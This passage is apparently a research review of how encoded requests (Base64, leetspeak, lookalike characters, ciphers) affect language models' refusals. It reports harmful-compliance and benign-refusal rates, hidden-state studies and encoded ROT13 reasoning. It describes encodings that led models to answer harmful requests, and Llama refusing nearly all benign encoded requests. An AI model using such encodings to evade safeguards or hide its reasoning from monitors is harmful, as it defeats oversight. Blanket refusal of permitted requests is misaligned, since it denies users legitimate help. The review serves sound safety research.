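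A simple rule marked short refusals as safe. A much larger language model sorted nearly all the other responses into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure, and indeterminate (empty or garbled output). The table gives the percentages for all five models combined and leaves out the indeterminate responses, which never exceeded 1.4%.

| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
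|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Emojis added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Lookalike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Leetspeak | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Leetspeak, lookalikes and emojis | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 |
| Base64 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

Base64 cut harmful compliance from 22.87% to 0.13%, or two responses in 1,500, but it also cut safe responses by more than half and raised comprehension failures to 65.6%. Counting only harmful answers would therefore make the models look far safer with Base64 than with plain English. Maddula also found that, of the 343 requests that had received a harmful answer in plain text, 299 led to comprehension failures in Base64 and 34 to safe responses.

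Most of this comes from one model, Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of all the harmful answers in the study. It complied with 91% of the plain requests and misunderstood 97% of the Base64 ones, so it appeared to improve almost entirely because it couldn't read the encoded text.

Many models wrote that they had decoded the Base64 when they had not, and then carried out a harmless task they had made up. Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce, instructions for folding a paper aeroplane, and the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B planned a pineapple-themed birthday party. GPT-4's line about the apocalypse is probably the same kind of error. When a model gets almost nothing from the encoded text, it produces text that is likely in general.

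Leetspeak produced stranger mistakes. Mistral 7B once read "573p-by-573p" ("step-by-step") as an image's pixel dimensions. With lookalike letters, the models sometimes switched language. Llama 3.1 8B wrote some Cyrillic text in 23 of its 300 responses.

### How reliable are these figures?

The failure rate with Base64 was 16% for Gemma 2 9B, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, and between 92% and 97% for the other three models. Llama's figure is suspiciously low, because the model could not decode Base64 in other tests, including Zhang and colleagues' study of lookalike letters, where three other models of similar size also could not. Llama never complied with a Base64 request in Maddula's study, and almost all of the 73% of its responses that were not failures count as safe.

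In most of these cases, the model probably refused a request it had not read, or had read only in part. It may sometimes have recognized a word or two, enough to prompt a refusal but not enough to write out the text. Maddula acknowledges that a short refusal does not show whether the model recovered the full meaning, and counts it as safe because it is safe in practice. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but the models may have failed to read Base64 more often than the reported 65.6% of the time.

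The automated labels also err in the opposite direction, by counting too many responses as comprehension failures. A human annotator agreed with the label on 93 of 100 randomly chosen responses, but confirmed only 19 of 29 labelled as comprehension failures in the three hardest forms. Six of the other ten looked like safe responses. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but neither error casts doubt on the large difference between Base64 and plain text.

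Maddula's study has no harmless requests, so it can't show by itself whether the models struggled with encoded text in general or only with harmful encoded text. General difficulty is more likely, because Zhang and colleagues found that models decoded harmful and harmless requests at rates within two percentage points of each other in 15 of 16 comparisons. Some of Maddula's encoded forms also added emojis or extra wording, so the changed characters may not explain the whole effect. None of the models in Maddula's study ran at full numerical precision, which may have made them worse at reading.

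A more direct check is to ask the model for the plain text. In their study of guard models, Zhang and colleagues showed a model the encoded request and told it to write out only the decoded text. They accepted small errors because an exact-match rule had rejected many genuine translations. They also required most of the important words to be present, since standard phrasing can make two requests look 90% alike even when one lacks the harmful part. This test is stricter than judging an answer, but a model that fails it might still decode the text if allowed to work step by step.

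A similar check in the lookalike study showed that all four models could read most of the text in lookalike letters, with success rates of 88% to 98%. Three of them also read every request in the mathematical bold alphabet, a set of bold letters made for formulas. Mistral 7B read none, and it refused 100% of both harmful and harmless requests. The judge in that study also counted irrelevant answers and repetitions of the code as refusals, so some of these refusals may have been confusion. A high refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without checking that the model can read the text. When it can, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, the harm gap, becomes informative.

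### What frontier models can read

Results from small models are a poor guide to the strongest ones. In a control test for *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of hidden messages, Claude recovered the Base64 message in 86 of 87 texts, and GPT and Gemini recovered it in all 87. Each model also recovered at least 53 of 56 messages in hexadecimal, which writes every byte as two characters. But the test scored recovered messages, so it doesn't show how much of the decoding happens before the model starts to write.

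Weaker models still have more trouble than stronger ones with less familiar ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. In the study, weaker models tended to fail at decoding, before they could start on the question.

A cipher is harder to read when nobody explains it. *Rashid* (2026) disguised text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French with a letter substitution that GPT-5.1 wasn't told, then asked the model to decipher the text and translate it into English. The prompt included example sentences and the meanings of some words. GPT-5.1 consistently guessed that the original language was English, and could not undo the cipher. But this task is much harder than reading most encoded jailbreaks, because the model had to identify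 the language as well as the substitution table. GPT-5.1 is also no longer among the strongest models, so the result doesn't show that current ones would fail, least of all on English text.

Frontier models working as agents can already break some ciphers that were designed to resist attack. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave five models two attempts at each task and counted a working attack as success. On the first tier of tasks, success rates ranged from 65% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 to 86% for Claude Mythos 5. On the full versions of the harder second-tier tasks, they ranged from 4% to 9%. Breaking a cipher over a long session is very different from reading a message in one pass, and these results don't show what the hidden states contain when the prompt ends. Still, a developer can't assume a code is safe to let through just because the model fails to read it at first sight, since an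 agent with time to work on the code may recover the request.

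## When the model can read the request, why does it not refuse as it would in plain words?

A language model learns to read encoded text and to refuse harmful requests at different stages of training, and from very different amounts of data. The usual explanation of encoded jailbreaks, which Wei and colleagues named mismatched generalisation, is that the model's abilities therefore extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

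### Mismatched generalisation

A large model picks up Base64 from the wide range of text in pretraining and learns to follow instructions written in it. Safety training uses a narrower set of examples, which probably includes few or no requests in Base64. The model can therefore read a harmful request in Base64 but may not have learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues distinguished mismatched generalisation from a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. A bare Base64 request exploits mismatched generalisation and a persuasive story in plain English exploits competing objectives, but many real attacks exploit both.

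This evidence is dated, since it comes from the models of spring 2023. The test used 32 harmful prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of the prompts when they were written in plain text and 11 under the Base64 attack. Claude v1.3 answered none in plain text and 12 under the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read Base64, answered one in each case.

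These figures overstate the effect of the encoding, because the attack changed more than the spelling of the request. In a simpler version that encoded only the input, GPT-4 answered three prompts and Claude answered none. The difference between one answer and three could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues also couldn't see what data the companies had used for safety training, so they had only indirect evidence for their explanation.

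This explanation implies that as larger models learn to read more codes, they can receive harmful requests in more forms that their safety training didn't cover. GPT-4 could not follow ROT13 reliably, but Wei and colleagues expected later models to do so, and by 2024 o1-preview could decode most ROT13 sentences whose plain text was a likely sequence of words. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix the problem and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported further support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that a model resists separately but not in combination.

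If safety training never covered a kind of input, the model could err in either direction, answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, though people usually take mismatched generalisation as a reason to expect more harmful answers. There was already a hint of this in 2023, when Claude v1.3 refused every harmful prompt in the role-play attacks but also refused a harmless control question in the same role-play.

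### Refusing harmful and harmless requests alike

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, and Tülu 3, which Allen AI built on the base version of Llama 3.1. Each model received 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. The requests are paired by theme, so a model that simply avoided sensitive subjects would refuse both a harmful request about defamation and its harmless counterpart.

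Each request came in three forms:

- plain text
- template only, where a line announces an encoding but the request below it is in ordinary letters
- encoded, where the same line introduces a request in Cyrillic lookalikes

The researchers chose lookalikes because all four models could read them. A language model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each response was a refusal.

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refused every harmful request and answered every benign one would have a gap of +1. In plain text, Llama refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the benign ones, so its gap was +0.82. When the requests were written in lookalike characters, it refused 99% of both, so its gap was 0.

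| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: lookalikes | Benign: plain | Benign: lookalikes | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

With lookalikes, Llama stopped telling harmful requests from benign ones. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 92% to 99%, so a test with only those requests would make it look slightly safer. Qwen had a slightly lower refusal rate on harmful requests but still treated the two kinds very differently.

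The models' refusal rates on harmful requests differ by up to 0.57 in plain text but by only 0.08 in lookalikes, and four identical models would typically differ by 0.04 by chance. On benign requests, the largest difference grows from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 in lookalikes. Benign requests therefore distinguish the models better in lookalikes, but when Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, they found only one that reported how often models wrongly rejected harmless text in the same transformation.

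The loss of the harm gap is statistically clear for Llama, Tülu 3 and Qwen, but not for Mistral. Mistral is also unusual because it refused only 38% of the harmful requests in plain text and more than twice as many when they were encoded. The harmful requests averaged about 12 characters longer than the benign ones, but matching the two sets for length changed the gaps by no more than 0.024.

The judge also counted repetitions and irrelevant replies as refusals. Two other language models checked a sample of 200 responses. One model's labels imply that 63% of the study's "refusals" were replies of this sort, and the other's imply 49%. Leaving out the repetitions hardly changes the gaps for lookalikes, but the irrelevant replies are still counted. It is therefore safer to say that Llama gave no useful answer to 99% of the encoded requests than to say that it declined them.

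Three models could read the mathematical bold alphabet. Qwen's gap there was +0.77, nearly as large as in plain text. But Llama refused only 59% of the harmful requests, down from 92% in plain text, and Tülu 3 refused only 44%, down from 95%. Mismatched generalisation would predict this drop. Yet Llama refused almost everything in another unusual alphabet, which it could also read.

A response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often attacks succeeded. They discarded the results of their automatic harmfulness judge because it flagged 61–70% of the responses to benign plain-text requests.

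Llama's blanket refusal of lookalikes protects only against formats that trigger it, and the model's results with bold letters show how easily that can change. It also makes the model useless to anyone who pastes in affected text by accident. One could defend the refusal on the grounds that few people have an honest reason to write to a chatbot in lookalikes, though the researchers take no position on this.

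### How much of the loss comes from the template?

The encoded prompts differ from the plain ones in two ways: the characters are different, and a line announces an encoding. The template-only condition separates the two effects. The loss of harm gap splits into

(plain gap − template-only gap) + (template-only gap − encoded gap)

where the first part is due to the announcement and the second to the characters. The figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

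| Model | Plain gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Loss from template | Loss from characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Most of Llama's loss occurs before any characters change. Adding the announcement to benign requests in ordinary letters raised its refusals from 10% to 83%. Qwen's refusals of benign requests hardly changed with the announcement, but they rose from 12% to 33% once the letters changed. For Tülu 3, the template matters more, and the effect of the characters is too small to distinguish from zero. For Mistral, the template and the characters have opposite effects.

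Llama and Tülu 3 share the same base model, so the much larger template effect in Llama probably comes from its later training. Comparing only plain and encoded prompts would have made the lookalikes appear responsible for the whole effect.

In the template-only condition, the announcement is false, so a model might reasonably repeat the request as the "decoded" text, which the judge counts as a refusal. A repetition detector flagged 38% of Mistral's responses in this condition, but it can't distinguish an empty repetition from a normal answer that quotes the request. The exact split is therefore less certain than the total loss.

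### Does more training close the gap?

If safety training covers too narrow a range of inputs, more of it might help. Researchers can test this with Tülu 3 because Allen AI published the model after each of three training stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The three versions are otherwise the same.

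Between the first stage and the last, the harm gap rose from +0.55 to +0.80 in plain text and from +0.20 to +0.46 in lookalikes. The model improved by almost the same amount in both, so lookalikes were still 0.34 behind plain text at the end, compared with 0.35 at the start.

Training that presumably contained little or no text in lookalikes still improved the model's responses to it, which is better than a strict reading of mismatched generalisation would predict. The improvement came from fewer refusals of benign requests, which fell from 45% to 16% in plain text and from 79% to 48% in lookalikes. That fits the training recipe, which includes harmless examples chosen to reduce unnecessary refusals. Refusals of harmful requests in lookalikes fell from 99% to 94%, a change of five requests that could be chance. A benchmark with only harmful requests would have shown no improvement, or even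 a slight decline.

The two gaps did not grow equally at each stage, though. The second stage added 0.24 to the gap in plain text and 0.09 to the gap in lookalikes, while the third added 0.01 and 0.17. Because there were only 100 requests of each kind, Zhang and colleagues treat differences below about 0.15 as unreliable, so the finding of equal improvement applies only to the whole process.

The plain-text results showed that the model was refusing fewer benign requests in general. The researchers had earlier looked only at encoded requests, where the drop in benign refusals seemed to show that training was gradually repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew that more hopeful conclusion.

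### Can a model recognise harm without refusing?

We can't tell from refusal rates what went wrong inside Llama. Its hidden states may no longer distinguish harmful encoded requests from benign ones, or they may still distinguish them while refusal depends on something else, such as a statement in the prompt that the request is encoded. Several studies of plain-language jailbreaks support the idea that a model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

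In an early study, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, the classifiers separated malicious from normal prompts with more than 95% accuracy. The classifiers did about as well on base models, which had received no safety training.

In the middle layers of chat models, the logit lens decoded malicious prompts into words such as "sorry" and "unsafe", and normal prompts into words such as "good". Base models, which had not been through safety training, showed no such contrast. With jailbreak prompts, the classifiers still detected malicious content in the early layers, but the decoded words in the middle layers became mixed. Zhou and colleagues concluded that safety training connects an existing distinction between malicious and normal prompts to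 refusal, and that jailbreaks disturb this connection.

They also measured how consistent the middle-layer words were across malicious prompts. At each layer, they took the five words the logit lens ranked highest for each prompt, found the five most common words across all prompts, and averaged the share of prompts in which each appeared. The average over eight middle layers was 0.66 for Llama 2 7B, which answered 5% of the jailbreak prompts, and 0.25 for Vicuna 7B, which answered 65%. Across seven models, the correlation between consistency and successful jailbreaks was −0.81. That fits their account, though seven models are too few to prove it.

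The classifier results are weaker than they look because the classifiers could have learned differences in style or subject. The malicious prompts came from published test collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. Accuracy was also close to 80% after a single layer, which seems too early for a model to represent the meaning of a whole request.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

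Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In a chat model, a few fixed tokens follow the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Without these markers, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%. This suggested that much of the refusal forms after the request ends, so the researchers compared two positions, the last token of the request and the last marker.

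Most harmful requests lead to refusal and most harmless ones don't, which makes the two properties hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions. Some were harmful requests that the model accepted. Others were harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. They gave each exception a score:

s = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₂)

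Here h is the hidden state, m₁ is the average hidden state for harmful requests that the model refused, and m₂ is the average for harmless requests that it accepted. The function cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a request has a similarity of 0.7 to m₁ and 0.5 to m₂, s is 0.2, so the request lies on the harmful side.

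At the last token of the request, the scores mostly reflected harmfulness, with positive scores for harmful requests the model accepted and negative scores for harmless requests it refused. At the last marker the signs reversed, and the scores matched whether the model went on to refuse.

The researchers then tested the effect of changing the hidden states. They computed a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the last token of the request, and a "refusal direction" in a similar way at the last marker. When they added one of these directions to the hidden states of harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of the requests with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction.

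To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. For these requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

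This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, although the comparison wasn't quite even. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to all the tokens because it had almost no effect when limited to the request. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction also produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. A strong signal of harmfulness does not always lead to a refusal, even in plain English.

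When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, it began to accept new ones too, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. Jailbreaks that add strings of odd tokens or present the request as role-play mostly weakened the refusal signal, and the harmfulness signal sometimes remained strong. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well.

A detector based on the harmfulness score also had mixed results. It caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got past Qwen2, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3. On role-play prompts, it caught 54% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. On text from a different source, OpenAI's moderation test set, the Qwen2 version caught only 20–51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding about 50 examples from that set raised the range to 83–95%. The direction that marks harmfulness also varies between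 kinds of harm, so a detector built from one set of requests can miss others, even when they aren't encoded.

### The recognition–enforcement gap

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues call this failure the "recognition–enforcement gap". The model's middle layers contain signals associated with harmful prompts, but these signals don't reliably lead to refusal. The researchers trained a small probe on each layer of models from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they changed the context of harmful prompts, for example by presenting the content as fiction, the models' refusals fell by 41%, while the performance of the middle-layer probes fell by only 6%.

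They warn that this doesn't mean a model understands malicious intent, and their training data give a strong reason for caution. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of explicit images, and the benign ones were 1,000 short sentences about happy home life written by a language model. A probe could separate these by detecting sexual vocabulary, or even cheerful sentences about homes. In Qwen3-4B, the probes already worked well after the first layer.

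The results on other data raise the same doubt. Liu and colleagues combined several layers into one detector and tested it on a mix of toxic and neutral texts. The Qwen3-4B version caught 99.96% of the toxic texts, but its precision was 84.46%, about the same as the share of toxic texts in the collection. These figures imply that it flagged nearly every neutral text too. Its AUROC was 0.60, not far above guessing. The contrast between 41% and 6% therefore shows that some feature of explicit text survives a change of framing, but it is much weaker evidence that the models had recognised a harmful request.

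The same pattern appears outside safety. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters answer maths and coding questions that have no valid answer, even though their hidden states contain a signal that the question is unanswerable. The signal's direction is almost perpendicular to the directions for safety refusals. Shifting the hidden states along the signal's direction changes how the models handle invalid questions, so the signal can affect behaviour even though it normally fails to prevent an answer.

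None of these studies of hidden states tested Base64, ciphers or lookalike characters. Zhao and colleagues used added strings, persuasion and role-play, and Liu and colleagues used framings in ordinary English. Much of the harmful wording stayed readable, so the model didn't have to decode it before representing the harm. The model may not have finished decoding an encoded request by the last token, so the signal there may be weak.

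Encoded jailbreaks may plausibly work, therefore, because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, but these experiments don't establish this. Zhang and colleagues tried to test it with a probe on their encoded requests and withdrew the result after finding a flaw in the method. The remedy depends on whether the harmfulness signal survives the encoding. If it does, a monitor could read it directly, or further training could connect it to refusal. If the encoding weakens the signal, the model needs training to tell harmful encoded requests from benign ones.

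## Do the middle layers represent encoded text as they do plain text?

A tool that reads meaning from hidden states is most useful if it works on both plain and encoded text. Whether it does depends on representation convergence, the tendency of inputs with the same meaning to have similar hidden states in the middle layers even when they are written differently. Researchers have found convergence for translations, for sums written in words or digits, and for the same language written in two alphabets. There is much less evidence for ciphers and almost none for Base64.

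### How a model rebuilds a word from fragments

Models have to assemble words even in plain English, because a tokeniser splits many words into pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out where in the model this happens. They chose English words that normally take one token, such as "poor", and gave each word to the model twice, once as that token and once split into two, "po" and "or". They used the one-token version's hidden state as the target, and scored the split version by the cosine similarity of its hidden state to that target near the end of the model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

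"Poor" scored 0.91 when split into "po" and "or", but "error" scored only 0.48 when split into "err" and "or", so models can fail even on common words. These failures affect the model's next-token predictions. Among the best-scoring fifth of words, the split and whole versions led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the worst-scoring fifth. After "advance" and "d", the model's predictions included "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

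To find the responsible components, the researchers used activation patching, which copies one component's output from one run into another and checks what changes. "Poor" and "error" end in the same fragment, so any difference at that fragment must come from the one before it. In pairs like this, the hidden state for the badly assembled word had an average similarity of about 0.43 to the well-assembled word's target, while the well-assembled word scored about 0.95. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) raised the similarity to about 0.71, closing 53% of the gap. No other single component had as large an effect.

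Pairs that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", gave the opposite result. Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward part closed 53%. So the model assembles a word in two steps. Attention first carries a signal from the earlier fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward part then combines it with the fragment already there.

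Longer words need a few more layers. The hidden state at the last fragment held most of the necessary information by layer 2 for words split into two fragments and by layer 6 for words split into six. The middle fragments pass information along. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers.

These experiments cover only words that the tokeniser can also write as one token. Encoded words are harder because their fragments don't spell an English word even when the model joins them correctly. After assembling "png", the model still has to turn it into "cat". In Base64, a fragment may also contain parts of two neighbouring words. An encoded word's meaning should therefore appear later than a split word's, if it appears at all, but Busigin and Pinter did not test this.

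### How to measure convergence

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of two hidden states a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, −3), the similarity is 0.

A high similarity means little by itself, because even unrelated texts can have similar hidden states in the same model. Researchers therefore subtract a baseline. If a sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to its translation and 0.7 to an unrelated sentence in the same foreign language, only the difference of 0.1 is evidence of shared meaning. For encoded text, the baseline is the similarity to an unrelated text in the same code.

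Another measure uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few items in a large dictionary. The items are called features, and many respond to a recognisable subject, such as diseases or political leaders. Two texts are similar if they activate many of the same features, which the Jaccard index expresses as a number:

J(A, B) = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

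Suppose a plain text activates features 2, 5, 9 and 14, and its encoded version activates 2, 5, 9 and 20. Of the five features active in either text, three are active in both, so J is 0.6. This is lower than the share of the plain text's features that the encoded version also activates, which is three out of four, or 0.75. In general, if both texts activate the same number of features, that share is 2J/(1 + J).

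The logit lens tests for convergence less directly. If it decodes the hidden state for an encoded or foreign word as the equivalent English word, the model probably represents the two forms similarly.

### Languages, sums and code

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that models process different kinds of input in a shared space. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared the hidden states at the last token. The hidden states of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers.

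They also applied the logit lens to Llama 3 while it processed 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation was more probable than chance. The English token was more probable than the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31, and the Chinese token overtook it only at the very end. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese.

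The fourth model, BLOOM, had no dominant training language. In its middle layers, the logit lens mostly returned symbols with no clear meaning, yet translations still had similar hidden states. Unreadable output from the lens therefore doesn't show that the meaning is missing.

Sums are a little closer to a code, since "5+3" and "five plus three" share no words. The hidden states for such pairs were similar, but this could partly be because the models' embeddings for "5" and "five" are already close. Sums with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", are a better test, and their hidden states were also more similar than those of sums with different values. When the models processed computer code, the logit lens often showed ordinary English words for what the code would do next.

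Wu and colleagues then used English words to change hidden states in the shared space while the model processed other kinds of input. The outputs changed in the expected direction, so the model appears to use this space to produce its answers.

This doesn't mean the hidden states contain the whole sentence. A model that represented only the topic could also beat the baseline, because a translation shares its subject and names with the original and an unrelated sentence usually doesn't. The result also may not extend to most ciphers, which are less common in training data than Chinese, arithmetic and code.

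### One language in two alphabets

Serbian allows a more controlled comparison, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one to the other. "Cat" is "mačka" in Latin letters and "мачка" in Cyrillic. Changing the alphabet changes every token but keeps the language, wording and meaning the same, much like a letter substitution that the model has already learned.

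In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. At each of the 62 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Karne recorded which of the 16,384 features in a dictionary were active at the last token. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap across all layers.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
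| Alphabet | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

Changing the alphabet had less effect than rewording a sentence in English. If both versions activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.73 means they share about 84% of them. Tokenisation also had a negligible effect, since sentences whose token counts differed more between the alphabets did not have noticeably less overlap.

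The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases fell in the first layer or two, rose to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declined. The overlap between the two Serbian alphabets stayed high until it dropped sharply near the output, where the model has to produce tokens in a particular script.

Individual features were less reliable than these averages suggest. Karne selected features that were active for both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and had automatically written labels describing a topic. The next table shows how often these features were inactive when the same content appeared in another form.

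| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In one example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The gap between the alphabets is barely visible at layer 16 and substantial by layer 53. Karne suggests that training data is the cause, since Cyrillic Serbian is probably rarer on the web than Latin-script Serbian. The selection required each feature to respond to the English original, which probably exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian somewhat but doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets.

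If a familiar alphabet can make a feature miss a third of its cases, an unfamiliar cipher could well make it miss more. Serbian is a favourable case because the model was trained on real text in both alphabets. It may have learned each separately and never need to convert between them, whereas it would have to convert text in a new cipher.

Some studies of script have found much less overlap. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts in Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, then looked for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that respond mainly to one language. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sets for the original and rewritten texts usually overlapped by less than 0.3, and the rewritten text had almost no overlap with English. Neuron overlap rose to only about 0.3 in the middle of the model, and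 feature overlap stayed low throughout. Even removing the accents from the rewritten text produced a largely different set. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understood the rewritten text better.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Karne's. Verma and colleagues counted only units that identify a language, and a unit that responds to Hindi in its usual script won't necessarily respond to Hindi in Latin letters. Karne counted every active feature, including those that represent the text's subject. Text automatically rewritten in Latin letters is also less familiar to a model than Serbian in either script, and in that respect it may be more like an encoded prompt.

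A model's hidden states can also represent the same meaning in two scripts and still differ by script. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) compared sentences in their native script with versions in Latin letters, averaging the hidden states over all tokens. The cosine similarity between the two versions fell with depth, while a probe's accuracy at identifying the script rose from near chance to nearly perfect in the later layers.

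### The same events in reverse order

Some encodings keep the words but change their order. The closest available evidence on these comes from *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested descriptions of causes and effects in English and Chinese. One forward example is "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads." The reversed version starts with the aroma and ends with the toaster. Only the clause order and connecting words change, so the text remains readable, unlike text reversed letter by letter.

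The main model, Qwen1.5 1.8B, answered 91% of questions about the forward versions correctly in both languages. Its accuracy on the reversed versions fell to 88.5% in English and to about 77% in Chinese, where this order is less common. Wang and colleagues then compared hidden states at the last token of each description, using only pairs for which the model answered both questions correctly.

English and Chinese descriptions in the same order were the most similar in most layers. Forward and reversed Chinese were the least similar in the middle layers, even though they used the same language and described the same events. In the final layers, all pairs became fairly similar. The researchers conclude that the model reaches a shared understanding when it reasons correctly.

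That conclusion goes too far. The forward description ends with the aroma spreading and the reversed one with the toaster heating, so the hidden states come from different words, which alone could lower their similarity in the middle layers. The high similarity in the final layers is also hard to interpret without a baseline of unrelated descriptions. Still, the experiment shows that a model can answer correctly about two versions of a text even when their middle-layer hidden states differ considerably. A detector that relies on close similarity to plain text could therefore miss a request that the model has decoded correctly.

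### A model that reasons in ROT13

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Ching Fang and Samuel Marks, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of English meaning behind a cipher. Fang and Marks took a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, and trained it to reason in ROT13. They collected the model's responses to ordinary user prompts, converted the reasoning to ROT13, and left the final answers in English. After filtering, they had 85,500 examples. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights and left the model's input and output token tables unchanged.

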